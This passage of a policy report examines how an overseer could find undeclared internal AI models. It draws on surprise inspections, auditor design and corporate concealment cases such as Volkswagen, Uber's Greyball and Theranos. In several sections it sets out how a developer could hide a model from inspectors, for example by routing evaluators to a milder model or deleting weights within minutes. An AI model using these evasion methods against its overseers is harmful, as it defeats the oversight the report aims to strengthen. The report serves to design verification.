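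According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press FDA Over Inadequate Inspection of Drug Manufacturing*, the Indian programme appears to have exposed widespread misconduct, including falsified quality records. The journalist Katherine Eban reported in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections receiving the FDA's most serious grade rose by almost 60%. Surprise may explain only part of that increase because, by the committee's account, the FDA chose plants it already believed had significant problems.

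One reason the FDA gave for ending the programme was that it had not set adequate criteria for judging it, according to *Drug Safety* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Send Follow Up Letter to FDA* says instead that the agency ended the programme because it saw the surprise visits as an obstacle to closer cooperation with India.

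In March 2022 the FDA began a better comparison, a pilot with about 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections planned across India and China. In this pilot, "unannounced" means up to 72 hours' notice and "announced" means at least eight weeks. By May 2024 the agency had started 110 unannounced inspections and 32 announced ones, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), and officials expected the final evaluation to take several years. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, later reported that the FDA had completed about 62% of the planned inspections. In May 2025, before the final results were available, the FDA announced that it would expand surprise inspections abroad.

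The pilot has shown that the practical problems are manageable. During the first phase in India, inspectors twice arrived to find another country's regulator already there, and once found that the company had gone out of business. They moved on to another plant the next day. Surprise visits need more staff, because the FDA sends two investigators for safety instead of the one it usually sent before.

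Companies may fix problems before an inspection when they have notice. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* reports that 50.6% of announced inspections in Finland resulted in the top grade, compared with 37.8% of unannounced ones. The study was observational, so inspectors may have saved surprise visits for businesses they distrusted. In dairies, unannounced inspections resulted in the top grade slightly more often than announced ones.

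On the Finnish checklist, low grades were much more common on unannounced visits for several items, most of which staff could put right in a morning. They were 11.7 times as common as on announced visits for displaying the previous inspection report, 9.2 times for hygiene in storerooms and 7.8 times for work clothes.

### Who pays the auditor

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this kind of arrangement can fail badly. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Plants could reportedly buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

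Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned half of 473 plants to a different auditing system for two years. For these plants, the researchers chose auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched that team's.

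Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants in the new one. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it the most.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effect of surprise revisits from the effects of random assignment and central payment. The auditors also knew which chimneys and pipes to measure, whereas inspectors looking for an undeclared model would first have to discover that it exists.

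Illinois has rules to keep auditors independent, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The state could copy one part of the Gujarat system fairly cheaply by having a second team repeat a random sample of each auditor's checks.

### Why more inspections may do little

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same researchers, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of Gujarat plants. They required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, and compliance improved only slightly.

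The extra visits probably did little because they went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year, and half of all plants less than once a year. The visits it chose found more of the extreme violators. Duflo and colleagues estimate that each of these visits cut pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from a mathematical model fitted to the experiment's data, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits did little.

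An inspector can choose whom to visit based on evidence and still keep the date secret, so this result need not conflict with the theory of random inspection, in which unpredictability keeps a rule-breaker from planning around the visits. A body overseeing AI developers could send most of its inspectors to those with an unexplained gap in their computing accounts or a credible tip against them, and keep a few random visits for the rest. The random visits would guard against bad information, which was a problem even for the Gujarat regulator. It chose its targets successfully but knew little about how much each plant polluted.

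### How warnings defeated inspectors at Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. Federal law already required surprise inspections of mines and made it a crime to warn anyone about them. Inspectors visited the mine often and issued more than 500 citations and orders there in 2009.

When inspectors reached the gate on these surprise visits, Massey's guards reported their arrival by radio, and other staff passed the warning to crews underground. The working areas were far enough from the entrance that foremen had time to improve the ventilation or spread crushed limestone, which stops coal dust from exploding, before the inspectors reached them.

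The federal mine-safety agency's 2011 investigation found that worn cutting equipment had probably ignited methane, and that coal dust Massey should have cleared or treated then carried the explosion through the mine. It also found that managers had recorded hazards in an internal book but left them out of the official one that inspectors read. Massey blamed a sudden natural inflow of gas, but the investigators rejected that explanation.

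The trials established beyond reasonable doubt that mine staff had warned crews about inspections. A jury convicted the mine's security chief, Hughie Elbert Stover, of lying to investigators about the warnings and trying to destroy documents, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The mine's superintendent, Gary May, pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct the inspectors and admitted helping to warn crews. In 2015 a jury convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate safety standards, a misdemeanour, but acquitted him of the felony charges. That verdict doesn't establish that he arranged the warnings.

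No one can prove that unannounced inspections would have prevented the explosion. Inspectors had found serious violations despite the advance warnings, and a panel of outside experts later concluded that the agency might have prevented the disaster by enforcing the law promptly.

After the disaster, federal inspectors began arriving at some mines at unusual hours and taking control of the telephones. A warning can spread much faster at an AI company than at a coal mine, since one message from reception could reach every engineer within seconds. An overseer would therefore need to secure the relevant records before its inspectors signed in.

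### Resident inspectors and access to undeclared places

One way to avoid the problem at the gate is to base inspectors at the site. Since 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors in offices at nuclear power plants, normally at least two per site. They move to a different plant after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees. The rules also forbid staff from announcing an inspector's presence to others at the plant, which is what Massey's guards did.

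No study has measured how much resident inspectors add, because every American nuclear plant has them, leaving no plants without them for comparison. Resident inspectors can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid down to a thin inner lining, although inspectors had worked at the site throughout.

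A resident inspector at an AI developer could have an ordinary staff account and attend planning meetings. That would make a widely used internal model hard to hide, but a project confined to a few people with separate accounts could still go unnoticed. Placing two inspectors at each of six leading developers would require only 12 people.

The second working model is the Additional Protocol, an agreement that more than 140 countries have brought into force with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency drew it up after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from inspections that focused on declared material. Under the protocol, inspectors can visit other buildings at a declared nuclear site. They can also ask to take environmental samples at any place they name, including undeclared places. If the country can't provide access,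 it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, for example at a neighbouring location.

Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice. During a visit to a declared site, they can ask to see another building there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. The country can protect commercial secrets through "managed access", such as by covering equipment, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. If the agency finds an inconsistency, it must usually let the country explain before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

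A day's notice is often acceptable for nuclear inspections because nuclear material, unlike a deleted model, leaves physical traces that are hard to clean up. In 2003, before Iran had signed the protocol, it kept inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for months while it renovated the building. The samples they eventually took still contained particles of enriched uranium.

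### What inspectors would examine at an AI developer

An inspector looking for undeclared models would compare the developer's declaration with the systems its staff use for work. No one has measured how quickly a developer could hide each kind of evidence, so the times in this table are rough estimates.

| Evidence | What the inspector would do | What it could reveal | Time needed to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
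| Register of stored weights | Search storage for very large files and compare their hashes with those of declared models | An undeclared model or checkpoint | Minutes |
| Job schedule | Compare the jobs listed as running with what the chips are doing | Undeclared training or use | Minutes |
| Internal access lists | List every model that a staff account or automated tool can reach | An undeclared internal deployment | Minutes |
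| Budgets and code names | Match each project's name, staff and spending to a declared model | A secret project | Days or weeks |
| The model staff are using that day | Trace requests from randomly chosen employees to the weights that answer them | A variant running under a declared model's name | Minutes |
| Chips, cooling and power equipment | Count them | Undeclared computers | Weeks or months |

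Suppose the access list contains 38 models and the declaration contains 35. One of the three extra entries is another name for a declared model, and a second is a retired version. The third, called Heron, has 60 users and its own budget. The inspector can ask who trained Heron, which jobs produced it, and why it isn't on the declaration. There may be a lawful reason, such as a training run below the reporting threshold.

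Code names are useful to inspectors because a large project needs a name its staff can use to book computing time, request money and arrange meetings. An inspector could ask for a list that matches every code name to a model, then search calendars and purchase records for names that aren't on it. But a careful developer could give a secret project the same code name as a declared one. The inspector would then have to notice that the declared project had too many staff or too much computing power for the work described.

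To check which model an employee is using, an inspector would have to follow a request through the company's system and compute the hash of the weights loaded on the chips that answered it. The name on the employee's screen isn't enough, because the software might show the name of a declared model while sending the request to a different one. Checking ten employees chosen at random from the payroll would be a reasonable start, but it would probably miss a model that only five people in a company of thousands use.

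Companies will worry that inspectors could leak their weights or research plans. Comparing hashes protects the weights, but budgets and calendars are harder to protect because someone has to read them. As in managed access, a company could redact unrelated details, and a neutral third party could settle disputes about what is relevant.

An inspection would still miss a checkpoint on a disconnected drive in someone's desk.

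### Securing records that can change quickly

Surprise adds little when inspectors are looking for a building or the heavy equipment inside it. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so a developer trying to hide 10,000 chips would have to move more than 160 tonnes of equipment. Even a week's notice would rarely be enough. By contrast, a 140-gigabyte model takes about two minutes to copy over a fast 10-gigabit connection and less time to delete. Switching the model that answers employees' questions may require changing only one setting.

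Inspectors' presence at headquarters doesn't stop these changes, because engineers can make them from anywhere. In 2009, European Commission officials made an unannounced competition inspection of the Czech energy company EPH and told it to block certain email accounts. During the inspection, the company let one account be unblocked and diverted messages away from other accounts. The Commission fined it €2.5 million in 2012.

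A preservation order, which is a legal instruction to keep specified records unaltered, addresses part of this problem. An overseer could send one to the developer and its cloud provider when inspectors arrive. Where a developer rents its computers, the cloud provider could copy the access lists and storage records before the developer's staff could change them. US authorities can already require cloud and email companies to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

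The order can't recover anything deleted before it arrived. It also depends on people obeying it, and Stover tried to destroy documents months after the explosion, when investigators were already at work.

Each entry in a tamper-evident log includes a hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry changes every hash that follows. If the developer sends the latest hash to the overseer every hour, it can't rewrite anything older than an hour without creating a mismatch. A similar design protects the public logs that web browsers use to check websites' security certificates.

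An inspector can't tell from these logs whether the developer recorded everything. Surprise inspections are most useful for testing this. An inspector could pick a few hundred busy chips at random and check whether the log already contains the jobs they are running. The developer would have had to leave a secret job out of the log before it knew about the inspection, and stopping or relabeling the job wouldn't hide it once the inspector had recorded what the chip was doing.

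Overseers should also treat gaps in a log as a finding that needs an explanation. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American air-quality monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors whose shutdowns seemed strategic. A single gap in a developer's log could come from a software fault, but repeated gaps on the same group of machines would justify a visit.

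### Who has this power today

No overseer appears to have clear legal power to arrive unannounced at an AI developer and search for undeclared models. The three American state laws don't provide for government inspections. In Illinois, a company will know when its auditor is coming. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models that companies agree to show them.

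The EU comes closest to allowing unannounced inspections for undisclosed models. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models don't mention entering a company's premises, but Article 75 gives the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over an AI system when the same company built both the system and its underlying model. Under EU product law, those powers include unannounced on-site inspections. The office could perhaps use them to check whether a company's chatbot complies with the Act. Because the powers concern that system's compliance, the company would probably challenge a general search for undeclared models.

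China's 2023 rules on generative AI let officials inspect services, and companies must cooperate. The rules exempt companies that don't offer the technology to the Chinese public, so they are poorly suited to finding internal models.

Police can search any company without warning if a judge issues a warrant, but in the United States they need evidence that a crime has probably occurred. An inspection law could require less evidence. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. The Court also said that inspectors can get a warrant without evidence of a particular violation if they show that they chose the workplace under a neutral inspection plan. A judge can issue it, the Court said, without telling the employer first. A state that wanted surprise inspections of AI developers could write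 such a plan into law, including random visits.

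## How firms in other industries hid things from regulators, and how it came out

Courts, legislatures and journalists have reconstructed in detail how some companies hid things from their overseers. An AI developer could use much the same methods as the companies in the six cases below, such as giving an overseer a different version of a product or leaving a room out of a tour. None of the cases involves an undeclared AI model.

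| Case | What the company hid | Overseer | What exposed it | Time until exposure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Software that cut emissions only during tests | US and Californian environmental regulators | Road tests by university researchers | About seven years from the first sales to the company's admission | Guilty plea; $4.3 billion in US penalties; six people indicted |
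| Theranos | The part of its laboratory with its own blood-testing devices | Federal laboratory inspectors | Employees who spoke to officials and a newspaper | Almost two years | Two-year ban from running laboratories; the founder went to prison |
| JPMorgan | The size of losses on trades made in London | Examiners stationed at the bank | Rival traders, then journalists | About three months | $6.2 billion in losses; fines of about $920 million |
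| Uber | That officials saw a false version of its app | Transport officials in Portland and other cities | Employees who spoke to a newspaper | More than two years | City audit with no further penalty; federal criminal investigation |
| Cruise | That its driverless car had dragged a pedestrian | California's vehicle regulator, among others | Another government agency | Less than three weeks | Suspended permit; founders resigned; $500,000 criminal fine |
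| Reedley laboratory | An unlicensed laboratory in a warehouse | No agency monitored private laboratories | A city officer who noticed a garden hose | About six months at most after the move to Reedley | Fraud convictions, none of them about the biological material |

### False versions at Volkswagen and Uber

Volkswagen's software recognised when a diesel car was in an official test and reduced its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Emissions rose again on the road. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

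Volkswagen staff also deceived regulators in person. The company met federal and Californian officials to get each year's models certified. Courthouse News reports that the engineer James Liang admitted attending one such meeting where his colleagues claimed the cars met the standards and hid the software. The company made false certifications for every model year from 2009 to 2016.

The evidence against Volkswagen came from road tests the company didn't control. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit. A BMW tested the same way mostly complied, so it was hard to blame the roads or the instruments. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had commissioned the study, and Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014, according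 to Automotive Fleet.

Regulators waited another 18 months for an explanation. Volkswagen at first denied using such software and admitted it only in September 2015, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reports. By then Californian officials had run their own tests, and regulators were refusing to approve the 2016 models until the company explained the results. Volkswagen's later convictions included one for obstructing justice by destroying documents, according to the Justice Department. The road tests had revealed a discrepancy but not its cause, which regulators learned by withholding an approval that Volkswagen badly wanted. A developer needs no approval to use a model internally, so its overseer would lack that leverage.

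Uber evaded regulators by identifying individual officials rather than test conditions. In December 2014 it was operating illegally in Portland, Oregon, where enforcement officers tried to book rides to gather evidence. Uber's Greyball tool identified their accounts and either cancelled the rides or showed "phantom" cars that never arrived, according to The Register's *Portland posts full report on Uber's dirty dealings with Greyball* (2017). Fortune (2017) reports that Uber blocked 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and denied 29 ride requests.

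The officers saw these rides fail, but cancelled rides are common. The Portland Mercury reports that 26 of the 29 requests came from a single account, so most of the evidence could have looked like one person's bad luck. If an officer had stood on the same corner with a second phone that Uber couldn't connect to the city, the difference between the two screens might have revealed the tool.

Portland learned of Uber's Greyball tool in March 2017, when *The New York Times* described it using documents and accounts from current and former employees. The Portland Bureau of Transportation published its *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) within two months. Uber said it would stop using the tool against regulators, and the audit found no sign that Uber had used it in Portland after the company began operating there legally in April 2015. The city closed the case without finding further wrongdoing, according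 to Willamette Week's *City of Portland Concludes Investigation of Uber* (2017).

An AI developer could use the same method on an outside evaluator by connecting the evaluator's known account to a milder version of a model. An overseer could check for this by sending the evaluator's questions through an account the developer can't recognise. If only staff can use the model, that account would have to be an employee's, and the overseer would need the company's cooperation or a legal order to use it.

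### The rooms Theranos left out

Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed that its own devices could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Federal inspectors toured its laboratory in late 2013. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that Theranos had told staff not to enter or leave the section that housed the devices, known as "Normandy", and that the inspectors saw a different section, with conventional machines bought from other companies (The Verge, reposted by Techyes, 2015). The inspection documents that The Verge obtained don't mention Theranos's inventions, which fits the *Journal*'s account.

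Theranos only had to keep a door closed to hide things from inspectors, whereas the mine at Upper Big Branch had to be cleaned up before they saw it.

The inspectors could have found the missing room by picking recent patients' results at random and asking to see the machine that produced each one. Some of the results would have led them to Normandy, unless staff had also falsified the records. Similarly, an auditor at an AI developer could take code that AI wrote for the company last week and ask which model wrote it, without starting from the company's list of models.

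Federal officials first inspected Theranos's devices in August 2015, almost two years after the company began testing patients commercially, according to Techyes' *Government says theranos lab poses immediate threat to public safety*. The FDA arrived without warning, and Dark Daily reports that its inspectors kept returning to two sites until 16 September. That November, the main federal regulator of clinical laboratories inspected the Newark site and concluded that conditions there put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Fortune (2016) reports that in October 2014, 29% of quality checks on the company's own devices fell outside the range Theranos itself considered acceptable. Theranos had those results in its records for a year before the inspection.

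Several Theranos insiders had tried to expose the company's problems. Tyler Shultz, a young employee, contacted New York's laboratory regulators under an alias, and the company responded to its critics with legal threats, according to Dark Daily. Shultz, his colleague Erika Cheung and the former laboratory director Adam Rosendorff became sources for the *Journal* reporter John Carreyrou, who says he couldn't have broken the story without them.

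The regulator's penalty was small. The Scientist's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS* reports that Theranos agreed to pay $30,000 and not to run a clinical laboratory for two years. The company closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

### JPMorgan's missing reports

Dozens of examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, worked at JPMorgan, but they depended largely on the figures the bank sent them. In early 2012 the bank's chief investment office, which invested its spare cash, was losing money on complex bets that traders had made in London.

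In late January or early February, the examiners noticed that daily profit-and-loss reports had stopped arriving. Their head examiner at the bank later told Senate investigators that the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had stopped them because he thought they gave the regulator too much information. The bank also blamed a data breach. When Dimon learned that his finance chief had agreed to resume the reports, he "reportedly raised his voice in anger", according to Financial Advisor.

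News accounts disagree about which report it was. Financial Advisor describes it as the chief investment office's, while Treasury & Risk (2013) attributes it to the investment bank, a separate division. If Treasury & Risk is right, restoring the report would not have shown the examiners the losses in London, though they would still have had reason to ask what else had changed.

Other figures were misleading too. Treasury & Risk describes a recorded conversation in which the trader Bruno Iksil complained about pressure to value the London bets about $400 million above market prices, which he called "idiotic".

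Traders at other firms noticed JPMorgan's bets first, because they were large enough to distort prices. Journalists reported the traders' complaints in early April 2012, and in May JPMorgan disclosed a $2 billion loss, which eventually grew to $6.2 billion. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reports that the Senate inquiry criticised the bank and also criticised its regulator for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades. In 2013 the bank paid American and British regulators about $920 million. US prosecutors charged two former employees with hiding the losses but dropped the charges in 2017.

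This case suggests that inspectors stationed at AI developers could miss things too. The examiners had offices in the bank and noticed that a report was missing, but outsiders found the losses first. A resident inspector would need to check figures at their source and, if a regular report stopped arriving, look more closely at the part of the company it covered.

### Cruise's account of a crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which ran her over and stopped. The Cruise vehicle's software misclassified the crash as a side collision and pulled the car over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Fortune (2024), citing documents seen by Bloomberg News, reports that in early messages to some regulators, Cruise said only that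 the car had stopped after hitting her.

The next day, Cruise briefed several government bodies. Some employees already knew about the dragging but hadn't told the colleagues who would brief regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Those colleagues learned of it while showing officials the video. According to Cruise's later summary of findings by a law firm it had hired, staff "played, or attempted to play" a 45-second video that included the dragging but did not point it out aloud. Connection problems disrupted some of the showings.

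California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed the cars, gives a different account. According to Luu's notes on the law firm's report, the department says the video it saw ended before the dragging. The department says it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

The law firm interviewed 88 people and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators at the briefings. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report left out General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that the day after the crash it had given federal safety officials a false written report that omitted the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The admission doesn't directly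 contradict the law firm's conclusion about intent, which covered the oral briefings, but it makes the company's conduct look worse.

SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that Cruise's two founders resigned within weeks of the suspension and that the company then laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff. The omission probably hurt Cruise more than the crash alone would have.

The Cruise case also shows that the employee speaking for a company may not know what others there know. An AI developer's policy staff might sincerely tell a regulator that they have listed every model while a research team is running another one. An overseer should therefore ask who compiled the list and which teams they consulted, and get answers from some of those teams directly.

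### The warehouse in Reedley

The Reedley laboratory hadn't declared anything to anyone. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, the only full-time code enforcement officer in a Californian town of 26,000 people, was following up a complaint about parked vehicles. She noticed a bad smell and a garden hose running into an old cold-storage warehouse, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Inside she found freezers, vials of blood and about 1,000 laboratory mice.

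The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab* reports that Harper told the county and the FBI. About two months later the FBI told her it had closed its investigation because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the site. City officials went in with a warrant in March 2023 and found thousands of vials, many unlabelled or labelled in code. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) read the English labels and counted at least 20 infectious agents, but didn't test any samples. An official can easily dismiss a finding that falls outside the agency's job. A regulator looking only for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP might likewise dismiss a smaller model that was dangerous for another reason.

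Before Reedley, the owner, Jia Bei Zhu, had a company warehouse in nearby Fresno. The Justice Department's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* explains that in mid-2022 a customer sued the company over faulty COVID tests and obtained a court-ordered inspection of the warehouse. The inspection revealed boxes of imported tests and fridges of pathogens, some of them in juice and soda containers. Zhu then moved the business to Reedley and changed its name. He later lied to federal investigators about who he was, giving them a false name.

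In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on all 12 counts, which covered fraud, misbranded medical devices and lying to federal officials. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) quotes the city manager, Nicole Zieba, who was surprised that none of the convictions concerned the biological material. Sentencing is due on 14 December 2026, though his lawyers have asked for a new trial, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

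Officials still disagree about what the laboratory was for. The Justice Department attributes the animals and pathogens to a failed attempt to make COVID tests and reports that federal agencies found no risk to humans. The House committee found no evidence that the company was making tests at Reedley. It argues that because the CDC tested nothing, nobody can ever know what the vials contained. An overseer that finds an undeclared model should therefore secure and test a copy before anything else happens to the model.

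A related site stayed hidden for nearly three more years. In January 2026 a former cleaner told the authorities about a house in Las Vegas where several people had fallen ill, according to The Pulse of NH's *Housecleaner said multiple illnesses tied to Las Vegas house* (2026). A company linked to Zhu owned the house. Investigators collected more than 1,000 samples there, and *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a presentation by southern Nevada's counter-terrorism centre (SNCTC), traces items from the house to California. Zhu's lawyer denies that his client was involved in any laboratory there.

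Zieba told the Fresno Bee that anyone searching public records could have found the connection (*A biolab was found in Vegas*, 2026). After finding one undeclared model, an overseer could similarly look for others that share its staff, budget or cloud accounts.

### Which routes could expose an internal model

Independent measurement exposed the longest-running of the six deceptions, but of the methods that worked in these cases, it would work least well on an internal model. Researchers could test Volkswagen's cars because they were on sale, whereas outsiders cannot obtain a model that only a developer's staff use. Measurements of the developer's chips and electricity use might reveal a large unexplained computing job, but they rarely identify the model.

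A developer may release work produced by a model it hasn't disclosed. Staff might use the model to write software that the company sells, or to solve a mathematical problem and publish the proof. Suppose an auditor gave the developer's best declared model the same problem 50 times, with the same tools, and it failed every time. The auditor would then have good reason to ask how the proof was produced. A team of mathematicians could have written it, or the declared model could have found it by running for much longer. Like the road tests, the mismatch would show that something needed explaining.

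Insiders are a more direct source of evidence because every internal model has people who build and use it. They were important in the Theranos and Uber cases, and a former cleaner exposed the Las Vegas house. A model doesn't cause smells or illness, though, so a cleaner would be unlikely to notice one. Those able to report it would mostly be engineers and managers, who have more to lose.

Journalists told the public about Theranos, Greyball and JPMorgan's trades, but in all three cases they relied on people who already knew something. If nobody who knows about an internal model will talk, a reporter has little to work with. JPMorgan's rivals noticed its bets, and competing AI developers could play a partly similar role because they hire one another's staff and watch one another's results closely. A rival might notice unusually fast progress, though it couldn't easily tell whether a secret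 model was responsible.

California learned about the dragging by comparing what different agencies knew, and this is probably the easiest method to copy. Officials could compare summaries with other states and check them against what a developer tells federal agencies, investors and government customers. They would need permission to see those accounts, and would still miss any model the developer had told nobody about.

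An overseer can notice a missing report only if it was expecting one, so this route requires regular reports. If California's quarterly summaries had to name models, an official could ask why a model listed in March was missing in June. JPMorgan's examiners noticed a missing report within weeks because they were supposed to receive it daily.

Proposals for AI oversight usually give lawsuits too little attention. A customer sued Zhu's company for compensation over bad tests, and the court's inspection order exposed the Fresno operation. People who sue AI developers over copyright or injuries can also demand internal documents, some of which may mention models that regulators haven't heard of. But judges often keep such documents confidential, so regulators may never see them.

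Chance discoveries like Harper's depend on physical traces. A local inspector might well ask about the wiring or noise of an undeclared data centre, but would see nothing unusual if a secret model ran on declared computers. Such a model could still cause an accident outside the company, like the Hugging Face break-in, but an overseer can hardly rely on such accidents to find secret models.

### The concealments nobody knows about

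The six cases can't show how often concealment works, because in all of them it eventually failed. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Fortune (2023) that "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught". The cases were also chosen because they resemble what an AI developer might do. A list of the largest or most recent frauds would look different.

Known cases can mislead about how secrets come out as well as how often. Suppose companies keep 200 secrets, 100 of them known to 500 people each and 100 known to five people each. If each person independently has a 1% chance of talking, about 99 of the widely known secrets will come out but only about five of the closely held ones. Someone studying the exposed cases would find that 95% of them involved hundreds of people, although only half of all the secrets did. Such a study would nearly always miss a secret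 like an unsafeguarded model used by five engineers.

The times in the table have a similar bias. Volkswagen's concealment lasted seven years, which is long for one that was exposed, but a concealment that began the same year and is still hidden can't be in the table.

### Estimating undetected fraud

One way round this problem is to study companies that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, whose fraud became public in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check closely what Andersen had approved, and investors and journalists were suspicious of these companies too.

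Dyck and colleagues counted a company as an Andersen client if Andersen signed one of its financial reports during 2001. They looked for frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light afterwards, then compared Andersen's former clients with other companies.

Suppose, for illustration, that frauds come to light at 9% of Andersen's former clients and 3% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups and the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients found all of it there, then 9% of the other companies were also committing fraud, and ordinary scrutiny caught only a third of them. If the extra scrutiny missed some, fraud was more common still, and ordinary scrutiny caught less than a third. That is why Dyck and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the undetected share.

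"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that only about one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. Scaling up the known cases gives an estimate that 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The paper puts the cost at 1.6% of the companies' stock-market value each year, or $830 billion in 2021.

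The result depends heavily on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. A lenient auditor might attract clients with something to hide. In the invented example, if the true fraud rate was 9% among Andersen's clients but only 4.5% elsewhere, ordinary scrutiny would have caught two-thirds of the frauds at other companies rather than one-third. Zakolyukina (2018), cited in *Fraud Power Laws*, separately estimates that 10% to 22% of companies misreport their accounts each year. That makes widespread undetected misconduct more plausible, but misreporting isn't the same as securities fraud.

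An overseer can't assume that the chance of finding a hidden AI model is one-third. Auditors check listed companies, and investors can profit or sue when they uncover fraud, while hardly anyone outside an AI developer has a similar reason to search for its internal models. But there are only a few leading developers, so an overseer could examine each one more thoroughly than anyone examines each of the thousands of listed companies.

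The method may be more useful than the number. Each year, an overseer could give some randomly chosen developers an unusually thorough audit and the rest the usual one, then compare how many undeclared models each kind finds. With perhaps a dozen developers, a single discovery would change the estimate greatly. The overseer could get more cases by randomly choosing individual data centres or research teams instead, though one company-wide secret could affect many of them at once.

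## Tips from insiders and interviews with staff

Even if a secret project leaves no trace in chip sales or building permits, some of the people working on it may report it unprompted, and an overseer can question others. Baker and colleagues consider both methods relatively simple because neither needs new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks whistleblowers as the highest priority among its ways to detect covert projects.

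Evidence from people matters most when a project needs few chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking chips to enforce limits on training, but names interviews and whistleblowers as ways to enforce limits on research.

### How often tips expose fraud

The claim that tips are the main way frauds are discovered rests largely on surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases. Tips exposed 43% of them, compared with 15% for internal audits and about 2% for external audits. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly 24% of all the cases. Most of the other tips came from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources.

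The survey asked each investigator about the largest case they had completed between January 2024 and September 2025. Fewer than a quarter of the 10,276 responses were usable. The survey also excluded cases in which the investigator wasn't reasonably sure who was responsible, so the sample favours solved frauds.

A bigger problem with applying the result to AI is that people committed all these frauds against their own employers. Those employers usually had good reason to welcome a tip, whereas a developer hiding a model from a regulator would want to prevent one.

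*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) is therefore more relevant, because it covers frauds by companies themselves. The researchers examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed it. The frauds are "alleged" because the companies settled the lawsuits without a verdict. In 152 cases, a person or body other than the company's own management or board exposed the fraud.

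| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
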